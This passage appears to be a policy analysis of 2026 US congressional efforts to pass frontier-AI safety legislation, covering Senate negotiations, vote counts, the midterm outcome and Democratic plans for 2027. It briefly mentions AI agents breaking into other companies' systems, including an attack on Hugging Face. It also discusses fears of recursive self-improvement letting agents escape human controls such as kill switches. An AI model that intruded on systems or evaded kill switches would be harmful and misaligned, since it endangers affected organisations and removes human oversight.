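Gold did not name the people who called the bill the only viable option, or say whether they worked for senators, companies or advocacy groups. A day later she gave her own, more cautious view, writing that the bill was "the most likely vehicle for action this year" but that disagreements pointed to "a rocky road ahead".

Her own claim, that the bill was the most likely vehicle, is much easier to defend than her sources' claim that it was the only viable option. A bill with a 10% chance of passing is the most likely vehicle if every other bill has a 2% chance, but it is viable only if 10% is good enough to take seriously.

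The deadline also changed as others repeated the claim. Gold's sources had put it at 2027, but LaCasse described the bill as the only realistic shot before the midterms. Most of that Congress's remaining working days fell in the two months between the election and the end of its term.

Whoever Gold's sources were, people close to a negotiation can gain by describing their bill as the only option, because lobbyists and undecided senators then have less reason to work on anything else. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, but the company did not publicly call the bill the only option. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote on September 9 that several "serious" safety proposals were circulating and that Congress should act before it adjourned.

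### What each sponsor brought

The bill seemed to have better prospects than its rivals because Thune, as majority leader, decided which bills the Senate took up. The 2023 version of his bill with Klobuchar had cleared the committee but expired without a floor vote, and this time he could schedule the vote himself.

But Thune also had to decide what the Senate would give up to make room for the bill. On September 15 he called it the "right approach" but said "we'll see", with everything else going on, "if it gets any traction", Roll Call reported. He could have advanced the bill himself by scheduling it, so the remark suggests that he was waiting for votes he did not yet have.

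As Commerce chair, Cruz controlled the markup, and he had already shown that he could stop AI bills outside the committee. In December 2024, when he was the incoming chair, Axios (2024) reported that he was one of a few Republican holdouts who had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of today's federal testing center. The bill had bipartisan and industry support, but Cruz saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. At a markup, he had proposed replacing it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar.

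The negotiators had therefore brought in the senator probably best placed to block them. His record also gave Democrats reason to wonder how strong a bill he would accept.

In July, Cruz was also weighing a rival to this bill, a package of technology bills from Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who wanted a single set of national AI rules. Politico's anonymous sources said he was wary of the package's chances in the Senate, but Punchbowl later reported that he would back her framework, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. The package may therefore have had the chairman's support, but it lacked Thune's sponsorship and a Democratic negotiator like Klobuchar.

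No rival effort combined the backing of Thune, the Senate majority leader, with that of the committee chair and a Democrat with a long record on the subject. Hawley and Blumenthal's effort had a sponsor from each party but lacked the support of both Thune and the chair. Even if the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, had passed the House, it would still have needed floor time from Thune, who was writing a different bill.

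These advantages were all in the Senate, however. The three sponsors still depended on Johnson to schedule a vote in the House and on Trump to sign the bill, and both men had spoken against new regulation.

### Counting to sixty

Klobuchar's role was to bring Democratic votes. If all 53 Republicans had voted to end debate, Thune would have needed seven of the 47 Democrats and independents, or about 15%. Each Republican who refused would have raised that number by one. He would have needed 17, more than a third, if ten Republicans had refused, and about 33, or 70%, if half his party had.

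Some Republicans were likely to defect. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected in September to a much milder AI bill. Hawley wanted mandatory testing and had opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, so he might have rejected a bill that overrode state laws without requiring tests.

Klobuchar may not have been able to find even seven votes. The 2023 bill had four Democratic sponsors, including her. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the White House in August wanted a statute, and with Klobuchar they would have made six. But one of them, Adam Schiff, later wrote a bill that would keep stronger state laws in place, so he might have voted against the Senate draft because of its limits on state law.

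Maria Cantwell probably mattered more than any other Democrat, because senators who do not follow a subject closely often look to their party's senior member on the committee. Roll Call reported that she opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Stricter federal rules might have won over Cantwell and colleagues who trusted her judgment, but would also have driven away Republicans who wanted industry to lead.

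Party leaders could not guarantee their members' votes because opinions within each party varied too much. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties, although Democrats generally favored heavier regulation.

A cryptocurrency bill showed how a bipartisan effort could fall short in that Senate. On September 8, Republican senators told Semafor that the bill was likely to fail the following week. According to Everett (2026), in *Senate Republicans say crypto bill likely to fail*, Democrats wanted ethics rules covering the president and his family, and two Democratic aides said there had been little movement on this. No one has reported that the AI draft involved the Trump family's business. But Democrats were evidently willing to withhold their votes from a bill that members of both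 parties had negotiated. The crypto bill was also competing with the AI draft for the same few weeks of Senate time.

### The days left before the election

Nearly eight weeks separated Gold's September 10 article from the November 3 election, but Congress planned to sit for only a small part of them. The House was due back from its summer recess in the week of September 14 and expected to leave again at the end of that week, which gave it at most five weekdays. The Senate returned the same week, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the week of September 28 as its last before the midterms, which gave it at most 15 weekdays over three weeks. The Senate probably had fewer voting days than that, since senators often arrive on Monday evening and leave on Thursday.

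Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. A delay would have given the House more time, but it would still have lacked a bill that could pass.

If the senators had introduced their bill on Monday, September 14, opponents could still have delayed Senate passage until about September 23, several days after the House had gone home. That schedule assumes Thune would have skipped the committee and filed a cloture motion the same day, which is faster than the rules normally allow. The Senate would have voted on cloture that Wednesday. Opponents could then have used up to 30 more hours of debate, so the Senate would have formally taken up the bill on Thursday night or Friday. A second cloture motion, on the bill itself, would have come to a vote around Tuesday, September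 22, followed by up to 30 more hours of debate.

So a determined opponent could have prevented enactment before the election even if sixty senators had supported the bill from the first day. The bill therefore had almost no chance of becoming law by the midterms, the deadline in LaCasse's version of the claim. The original version set the deadline at 2027, so it depended on the lame-duck session.

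As of July 21, IAPP counted 33 working days left in 2026 that the House and Senate had in common. If the House took its usual August recess, at most 14 of those could have come before the election (nine weekdays in late July and five in September), leaving at least 19 for November and December.

Nineteen days is enough to pass a bill that the leaders of both chambers want, but the 2024 lame-duck session was a discouraging precedent. Cantwell said at a later hearing that seven AI-related bills, including the earlier Thune-Klobuchar bill, had left the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress and then "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", IAPP reported.

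### Reasons to doubt the bill's chances

In mid-September, John Barrasso saw no AI solution close to a vote. As majority whip, he was responsible for counting Republican votes, so his doubts carried more weight than another senator's would have. He cited the tight timeline and other priorities, but did not say the bill was a bad idea.

John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican with his own kill-switch bill, was more pessimistic. He told Semafor that passing an AI bill "would be impossible", certainly before the midterms and likely during the lame-duck session as well. He also thought his own proposal seemed like the only doable one in the near term, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Within a week of Kennedy's comments, Gold's sources had called the Senate draft the only viable option. Kennedy's prediction about the Senate draft helped the case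 for his own bill, so it is weaker evidence than Barrasso's.

The House was an even larger obstacle. When Johnson appeared beside Trump and the AI executives at the White House on September 29, he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). House members can force a vote against the Speaker's wishes if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. The 214 Democrats would have needed at least four Republicans willing to defy Johnson and probably Trump.

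Political conditions had looked poor since the spring. In early June, Semafor reported that the prospects for any AI bill in 2026 were growing "narrower by the day". Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* (2026) judged later that month that Congress was unlikely to act without broader agreement inside the administration and among lawmakers. The summer's break-ins changed how urgently members spoke about AI but did not produce that agreement.

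#### Whether Democrats should have waited

Democrats expected to control at least one chamber in January, and a House Democratic panel that included Ted Lieu was already working on AI policies for a possible majority, according to the Miami Herald. Democrats who disliked the draft's limits on state law could therefore hope for better terms a few months later.

That hope was only partly realistic. A House majority would let Democrats stop any bill that overrode state laws, because they would decide what came to the House floor. It would help them much less in passing a strict law of their own, because Trump would still be president and the Senate would still need sixty votes to end debate. Axios noted that Democratic gains would not guarantee drastic changes in policy, because the party was divided over how aggressively to regulate AI. The Miami Herald reported the same division in June, between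 Democrats who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules.

Waiting would also seem risky to anyone who believed the summer's warnings. If the next serious incident was likely within months, a weak law in December could be more useful than a strong one in 2028.

Supporters of overriding state laws had the opposite incentive, because if Democrats were going to win the House, the lame-duck session could be the last good chance for years to limit what states could do. This probably made Cruz and the companies more eager to finish in 2026, and gave Democratic negotiators a reason to ask for more in return.

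#### Electricity bills and the defense bill

A different AI measure had a better chance of passing Congress before the election. News From The States reported on September 28 that the only plausible candidate was a "relatively toothless" measure aimed at the electricity costs that AI imposes on consumers. AI data centers use a great deal of power, and members of both parties hear about electricity bills from voters who have no opinion on frontier models. Senators also have few reasons to object to the measure because it demands little of anyone.

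This is consistent with Gold's sources, who were talking about safety legislation, but it shows how little Congress could agree on in the fall of 2026. The measure with the best prospects dealt with the cost of AI to households and would have done nothing about agents breaking into other companies' systems.

Some senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in mid-September that the effort had taken on new significance because of the debate over AI safety. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could end up in court. Depending on its wording, an exemption might let them coordinate, but it would not require them to do anything.

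A narrow provision like this one could realistically be added to the defense bill, but adding a whole system of federal oversight would have been harder. Still, if the three senators had agreed on a text, they too might have attached it to the defense bill instead of spending more than a week of floor time on it. The Senate draft may have been the most promising text without needing to pass as a separate bill.

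### How the talks lost momentum

The schedule had already slipped before September. In June, Cruz told Politico that he expected a markup of AI bills with "a real chance of passing into law", chosen after a review of where the parties could agree. He was reportedly aiming for July 29, but IAPP noted about a week before that date that nothing was officially scheduled.

At a July 30 hearing on fiber permits and AI threats to communication networks, Klobuchar said she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). This was well before Jacob Coxon's resignation drew wider attention to the bill.

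Gold's article on the bill's growing momentum came out on September 10, two days after Coxon resigned. It described a consensus forming behind the scenes, though progressives were already asking for more. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had posted a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

Gold reported the renewed disagreement early the next morning. But Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the committee, had already criticized the talks on X on Wednesday, September 9, before the article about their momentum appeared. Gold's headline said that disagreements had "reemerged", and Cantwell had argued in July for stronger federal testing. The negotiators had never clearly had her support, so they probably did not lose it overnight.

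On Monday, September 14, Gold and Wu still thought the talks could advance that week. Trump called AI risk a hoax the same day. On Tuesday, Thune wondered publicly whether the bill could gain traction, and on Wednesday, Everett and Gold described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut". The outlook had gone from growing momentum to almost no chance in six days, during which the senators published none of the bill's text.

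Trump's posts may have made Republicans more cautious, but the limited time left before 2027 could by itself explain most of the change. The optimism on September 10 was about introducing a bill, which three senators can do quickly. When reporters asked about votes, the answers were much less optimistic.

### Two attempts at unanimous consent

On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. The request failed, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026) reported that Rand Paul had objected.

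Kennedy had told Semafor beforehand that he didn't know whether anyone would object. Paul cited risks in the proposal and the need to understand AI regulation better before adopting it, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion piece that took his side. His concern about haste had some basis, since senators had received the bill that week and a shutdown requirement for software that hospitals and banks depend on deserves at least a hearing.

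One objection was enough to block the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators supported a kill switch. But even a bill that left every decision with the companies could not pass by the fast procedure. The Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune draft would have let the government block a model's release, so it was even less likely to pass without an objection. Thune would have needed to use the slow procedure or attach the draft to a larger bill.

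The second attempt, at the end of September, was on the AI Safety Board bill, which Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing. Cruz objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on October 1 that Warner intended to continue. The Senate was still passing legislation in its final week before the election, including two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

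When Cruz objected, he was also saying that he wanted an AI bill of his own to advance. The two positions are compatible. Committee chairs often resist requests to take a major bill straight to the floor, and approving Warner's board that way would have put compulsory early access into law with no markup and no concession on state laws. Democrats could still conclude that any AI safety bill in the Senate had to be one Cruz accepted, since he had told them to be patient with his talks and had also closed off an alternative.

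### Competing explanations for the standstill

Semafor reported the standstill on the morning of September 29, the day AI executives signed their voluntary accord at the White House. Cruz said he wanted to go ahead but that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Semafor. Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election but described her own work on the bill as ongoing.

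Cruz's explanation is true but incomplete, because he did not say who was failing to agree. He might have meant Klobuchar, who was negotiating the text with him, or Cantwell and the other committee Democrats, who were not part of those talks. He could have held a markup without any of them, but he had said since June that he wanted to advance only bills that could become law. A bill that left the committee on a party-line vote would have reached the floor at least seven votes short.

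Punchbowl's sources gave a different reason, according to Newsquawk's summary. They said the three senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

Anthropic has no vote in the Senate, so it could have affected the bill only by influencing senators. Its position could have mattered because the senators wanted the industry's support to reassure Republicans, or because criticism from a safety-minded company gave Democrats a reason to hold out. OpenAI's support for the talks would not have offset that criticism, and it may have made some Democrats more suspicious of the draft.

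The explanations are compatible if the basic dispute was over how much power the government should have. Cantwell wanted mandatory tests by federal scientists, Anthropic resisted a continuing government power to stop its models, and Republicans wanted industry involved in setting any federal standard. Each change that satisfied one side risked losing another's support, and the negotiators had only a few weeks of Senate time to find a version with enough support.

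## How the November election changed the dispute

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. In *Democrats win control of Congress in 2026 midterm elections*, Miller (2026) called the victory historic. In the Senate, Democrats and the two independents who caucus with them went from 47 seats to 56, and Republicans fell from 53 to 44. In the House, Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 seats, the largest majority for either party since 1990. Runoffs in two Louisiana districts in early December could raise that total to 262.

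When the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, John Thune will lose control of the Senate floor and Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell is in line to take. Hakeem Jeffries, who asked in September for immediate action on AI, is set to replace Mike Johnson as Speaker of the House. The Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune bill had looked like the best hope for 2026 mainly because Thune and Cruz held those positions, an advantage the same text would not have in 2027.

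### What voters said about AI

According to Hickok and Rotenberg, 56% of voters in NBC News' exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In the same polling, 76% opposed building a new data center in their community. Voters favored restrictions on data centers in 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

The 56% figure is high, but it is weak evidence of how much voters cared about frontier models. The question combined AI with data centers, so someone worried about an electricity bill counted the same as someone worried about losing control of a superintelligent system. The figure also doesn't show what voters wanted. Someone who wanted more data centers for the jobs they bring could also have called the subject a major factor, although such voters were probably a minority, given the 76%.

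Hickok and Rotenberg also cite Pew Research Center surveys that show a longer trend. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2026 the figure was 52%, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. The summer's break-ins cannot explain the change, because Pew took the second survey before they became public.

PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the Senate result to voters' frustration with Trump, and Chuck Schumer said afterwards that people wanted "real economic change", so AI probably did not decide the election. But politicians respond to what they think voters want, and after November a Democrat asking for floor time on AI could point to a national poll.

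### Bargaining in the lame-duck session

Before the election, a Democrat who turned down a weak AI bill was betting that the party would win at least one chamber. Democrats won both, so when members returned on November 9, they could refuse any offer and wait eight weeks for a Congress in which their own leaders would choose which bills to take up.

Democrats gained less by waiting than the seat count suggests, because Trump has to sign an AI law in either year. If a bill was strict enough for him to veto in December, he would presumably veto it in March too. Democrats would still be able to start work without a Republican chair's permission, write the text themselves, hold the markup in a committee they run, and attach AI provisions to spending or defense bills. Lori Trahan's decision in November to let stronger state laws survive under her House bill fits this change, since Democrats had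 less need to give up state laws to get a vote.

Republicans who wanted to override state laws were running out of time. Their best chance was to offer much stricter federal rules in exchange for preemption before the session ended. But many Republicans disliked strict federal rules as much as state ones. They could instead let the session end and rely on Trump to veto whatever the next Congress passed, though this would leave the state laws in place.

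Companies that wanted a single national standard had more reason to hurry. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins. A company that had rejected a federal duty in September might reasonably have accepted it in December if the bill also overrode the state laws.

The session included fifteen departing Republican senators, seven who were retiring and eight who had lost a primary or the general election. Their presence could have helped a compromise, because departing members can vote without worrying about their next campaign. Thom Tillis, for example, had wanted a way to punish AI companies that broke industry rules, and he had only a few more weeks to vote in Congress. But none of the fifteen could bring a bill to the floor, because Thune and Johnson still controlled what came up for a vote.

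#### The Senate bill in early December

Cruz had told Everett and Gold in September that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. No markup appears to have taken place by early December, and the three senators do not appear to have introduced their bill.

Because nobody had introduced the draft, it would not expire with the old Congress, and a senator could introduce the same text in January. To advance it, Cantwell would have to schedule the markup and Schumer would have to bring it to the floor. Cantwell had criticized the draft in September and published a stricter plan in October, so she would have little reason to start from the draft, though she might borrow parts of it to attract Republican votes.

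#### Chips in the defense bill

That left the annual defense authorization bill as the most realistic way to pass AI provisions before the end of the year. The Senate version included controls on chip exports and the House version did not, so negotiators had to resolve the difference.

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run frontier models, so export controls can slow down a foreign developer. They address Johnson's fear of losing the lead to China, but they don't require American developers to test models or report incidents, and they would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face.

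Chip controls and safety testing are still connected politically, because limiting China's access to chips weakens the argument that testing would make American companies lose the AI race. Supporters of testing could therefore want chip controls as a first step. Some Republicans who oppose testing could also vote for the controls, though they might then be voting against an administration that had defended Nvidia's sales to China.

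Chip controls are also likely to come up again if the final defense bill leaves them out. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, made stronger export controls part of his plan for 2027. On December 7, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for a pause on chip sales to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

### A new committee or the existing ones

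Once Senate Democrats knew they would have the majority, they began to disagree about who should write an AI law. The Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that they were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

Senate bills on frontier models have usually gone to the Commerce Committee. But Judiciary handles much of the law on liability, Armed Services handles military uses, and Homeland Security has held hearings on the break-ins. A bill that covers all of these subjects could stall because each chair would want a say in it.

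#### The select committee

Before the election, on September 29, New Mexico Democrat Ben Ray Luján had called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. A select committee is set up for one subject and works alongside the standing committees. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported that Luján thought Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy.

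John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had just won re-election, took up the idea in a November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. He wanted both to say what they would do about AI. He asked for a plan ready on the first day, with independent evaluation of AI companies, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

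He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop still better ones. He feared that AI systems could advance this way "beyond our ability to control them". This ban would be narrower than one on superintelligence, and has the advantage that people can observe the process before it finishes. But it is hard to decide where the process begins. A model that fixes an error in its successor's code helps improve AI, and few people would want to outlaw that. A law would have to specify how much of the work people must still direct or check.

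Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reported that Hickenlooper wanted to compete with China while regulating frontier models much as the government regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes. He was not asking for a halt to AI, and in the letter he praised its potential for medicine and agriculture.

Hickenlooper wrote only briefly about the select committee in the letter, saying that it should have "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology and could "complement" the relevant existing committees. He did not say whether it could write and approve bills. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can, but the select committee on competition with China that the House set up in 2023 could only investigate and recommend. An AI committee with only those powers would attract attention and build expertise, but Cantwell and the other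 chairs would still decide which bills advanced. If it could also write and approve bills, it would take over some of those decisions.

Ron Wyden of Oregon and other incoming chairs had doubts about creating a select committee. Chairs have an interest in keeping control of a major subject, but there were also practical objections. The standing committees already had staff, rules and many AI bills. A select committee would need members, a budget and an agreement about its powers before it could hold its first markup, and Democrats had said they wanted to move quickly.

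Republicans could delay the committee further. The Senate can create a select committee by resolution, without the House or the president, but opponents can filibuster the resolution, so the majority may need sixty votes. A committee with equal numbers from each party would be easier to agree on than one designed to benefit the Democrats. Luján had stressed that his committee would be bipartisan. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that the committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which is unlikely to win Republican votes.

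#### Van Hollen's joint committee

Van Hollen entered the race for Democratic leader on November 12 and made AI one of his main arguments against Schumer. At a news conference a week later, he said that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. He wanted mandatory safeguards, liability for harm caused by AI products, and changes to Senate procedure so that powerful companies could not stall legislation indefinitely (Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

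Van Hollen set out a fuller plan in a reply to Hickenlooper, which *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) described on November 23. The Senate would first pass existing bipartisan bills on AI safety, affordability and national security. Congress would also set up a bipartisan joint committee to develop further legislation, while the standing committees would get a stronger role in overseeing the industry.

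Van Hollen wanted mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies. He also wanted to ban recursive self-improvement that could let agents escape human controls such as kill switches, while Hickenlooper had only asked Congress to consider a ban. Van Hollen would also reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until lawmakers closed it in 1995. That proposal has received less attention than the committees but might matter as much, because in 2026 members of Congress depended heavily on AI companies and executive agencies to explain what the models could do.

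A joint committee has one clear advantage over a Senate one. The House and Senate must eventually pass the same text, and members who have heard the same witnesses may find that easier. Congress has tried this with a dangerous technology before. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nuclear legislation for both chambers and, unusually for a joint committee, could approve bills. Its members became experts, but critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it. An AI committee would also risk becoming too close to the industry, particularly if companies supplied most of its information.

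#### Schumer's plan and the leadership vote

Schumer preferred to work through the existing committees. His spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months working with the incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda so that the party could "hit the ground running" in January. The aim was comprehensive legislation that would address risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping the United States a leader in innovation. The spokesperson did not say what the legislation would require of AI companies.

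This method is the quickest to start and the least likely to offend the chairs. It could also repeat the problem with Schumer's private forums of 2023, which produced a roadmap but no law. Hickok and Rotenberg wrote just before the leadership vote that the next leader must do the work in public. Senators always draft some of a bill in private, so months of private preparation need not be a bad sign. Public hearings before the markups would answer most of the criticism.

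The candidates differed less than they appeared to during the campaign. Van Hollen did not want existing bills to wait for his joint committee, and both men would have relied on the standing committees in the first months of 2027. They differed more on how far to change the Senate's procedures and how openly to confront the companies.

On December 1 Schumer won the Senate Democrats' leadership election by 38 votes to 12. It was their first contested leadership election in more than 30 years, according to Kight's *Schumer reelected as Senate Dem leader* (2026). The votes total 50, six short of the 56 members, and ABC News could not establish whether some members were absent or abstained (*Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026).

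Schumer's reelection as Democratic leader is weak evidence of what Democratic senators think about AI. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) found that the main concerns included Schumer's long tenure and the lack of chances for other senators to advance. Some senators held back their public support while negotiating for committee seats. A senator could have wanted mandatory testing and still voted for the leader who had just won nine seats. After the vote, Van Hollen said he and Schumer would work together, and he expected changes in how the Senate does business. Neither man mentioned a joint committee in the remarks ABC News quoted.

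### What a Democratic majority still cannot do alone

The table shows how many Republicans the Democrats need at each stage, if every member votes and no Democrat or independent defects.

| Step | Old Congress | New Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | At least 4 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 13 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 76 | 28 to 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 20 | 11 |

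#### Finding four Republicans

House Democrats will be able to pass a bill without any Republican votes, even if more than 40 of their own members vote against it. In the Senate, Democrats still need at least four Republican votes to end debate.

Four names are plausible. Josh Hawley has a mandatory testing bill and was asking for a vote on it in September, Solender reported. John Kennedy wants developers to build kill switches. Todd Young worked with Cantwell on voluntary guidelines and testing. Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*).

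Writing a bill that all four would support is much harder. Kennedy would leave the shutdown decision with the company, while Hawley wants federal testing backed by fines, and Young's earlier bill was voluntary. Thune wanted a limited law, and as minority leader he would take a risk by helping Democrats defeat a filibuster by his own members. Cruz objected when Mark Warner tried to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, and he could still object to such requests after losing the chair.

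Democrats also have to stay united. On December 7, Slotkin called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data center construction, which Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had already supported in some form. But the majority now includes new senators from Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, who may be wary of a pause. If five Democrats vote against a bill because they think it is too strict, it will need nine Republican votes instead of four, and those Republicans will probably want it even weaker.

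#### Changing the sixty-vote rule

Van Hollen wanted Senate rules that would give more bipartisan bills a vote. A simple majority can in practice change how the Senate applies its rules, as Democrats did in 2013 and Republicans in 2017 to end filibusters of nominations. With 56 seats, Democrats could do the same for ordinary bills even if five of their own members voted no. If six did, Vice President Vance would break the tie.

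Ending the filibuster would let Democrats pass a stricter AI bill, but Trump would be more likely to veto it. Any later Republican majority could also override state AI laws with 51 votes.

Congress can also avoid the filibuster through a budget procedure called reconciliation. Senate rules limit it to provisions that mainly affect spending or revenue. Democrats could perhaps use it to pay for more testers at Commerce or the Energy Department's laboratories, but probably not to require companies to cooperate with the testers. The president can veto a reconciliation bill too.

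#### Getting past the president

Trump remained opposed to regulation in September, Roll Call reported. To override a veto, Democrats would need the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans. That many might vote against him after a disaster, but it seems unlikely for a bill that divides them as much as the 2026 proposals did.

A veto is not certain, though. The accord Trump signed with six AI companies in September says that writing its measures into law may eventually make sense. He would struggle to describe a bill requiring the accord's outside audits as hostile to the industry, since he had praised the companies for agreeing to them. Such a bill would fall short of what Cantwell wants, but she could try to add a common standard for the auditors. Trump's view of Schumer also changes quickly. ABC News reported that he said in late November that working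 with Schumer would be "very hard", and a week later that Schumer "deserves it".

Democrats could also put AI provisions into a bill that Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defense bill. If he vetoed it anyway, Congress might override him, as it has before. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within days. Republicans who would not have overridden a veto of a technology bill voted to override this one to save the defense bill. This approach works best for a small provision, because the defense bill still needs sixty votes in the Senate, and some supporters could vote against it if it included a large AI program.

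The new majorities can use some powers without Republican votes. They can refuse to take up a bill that overrides state laws. Their committees can issue subpoenas, so Sam Altman will not be able to simply decline an invitation as he did in September. The Senate can also hold up Trump's nominees until the administration publishes its framework for testing models. None of this requires anyone to test a model before release, but sworn testimony could establish facts that a later law would need.

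Both parties will also be thinking about the 2028 presidential election. Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition". If Trump vetoed a strict bill, Democrats would have shown voters what they stand for, but there would be no federal law on frontier models until at least 2029. A modest bill that he signed would take effect sooner and give both parties some of the credit.
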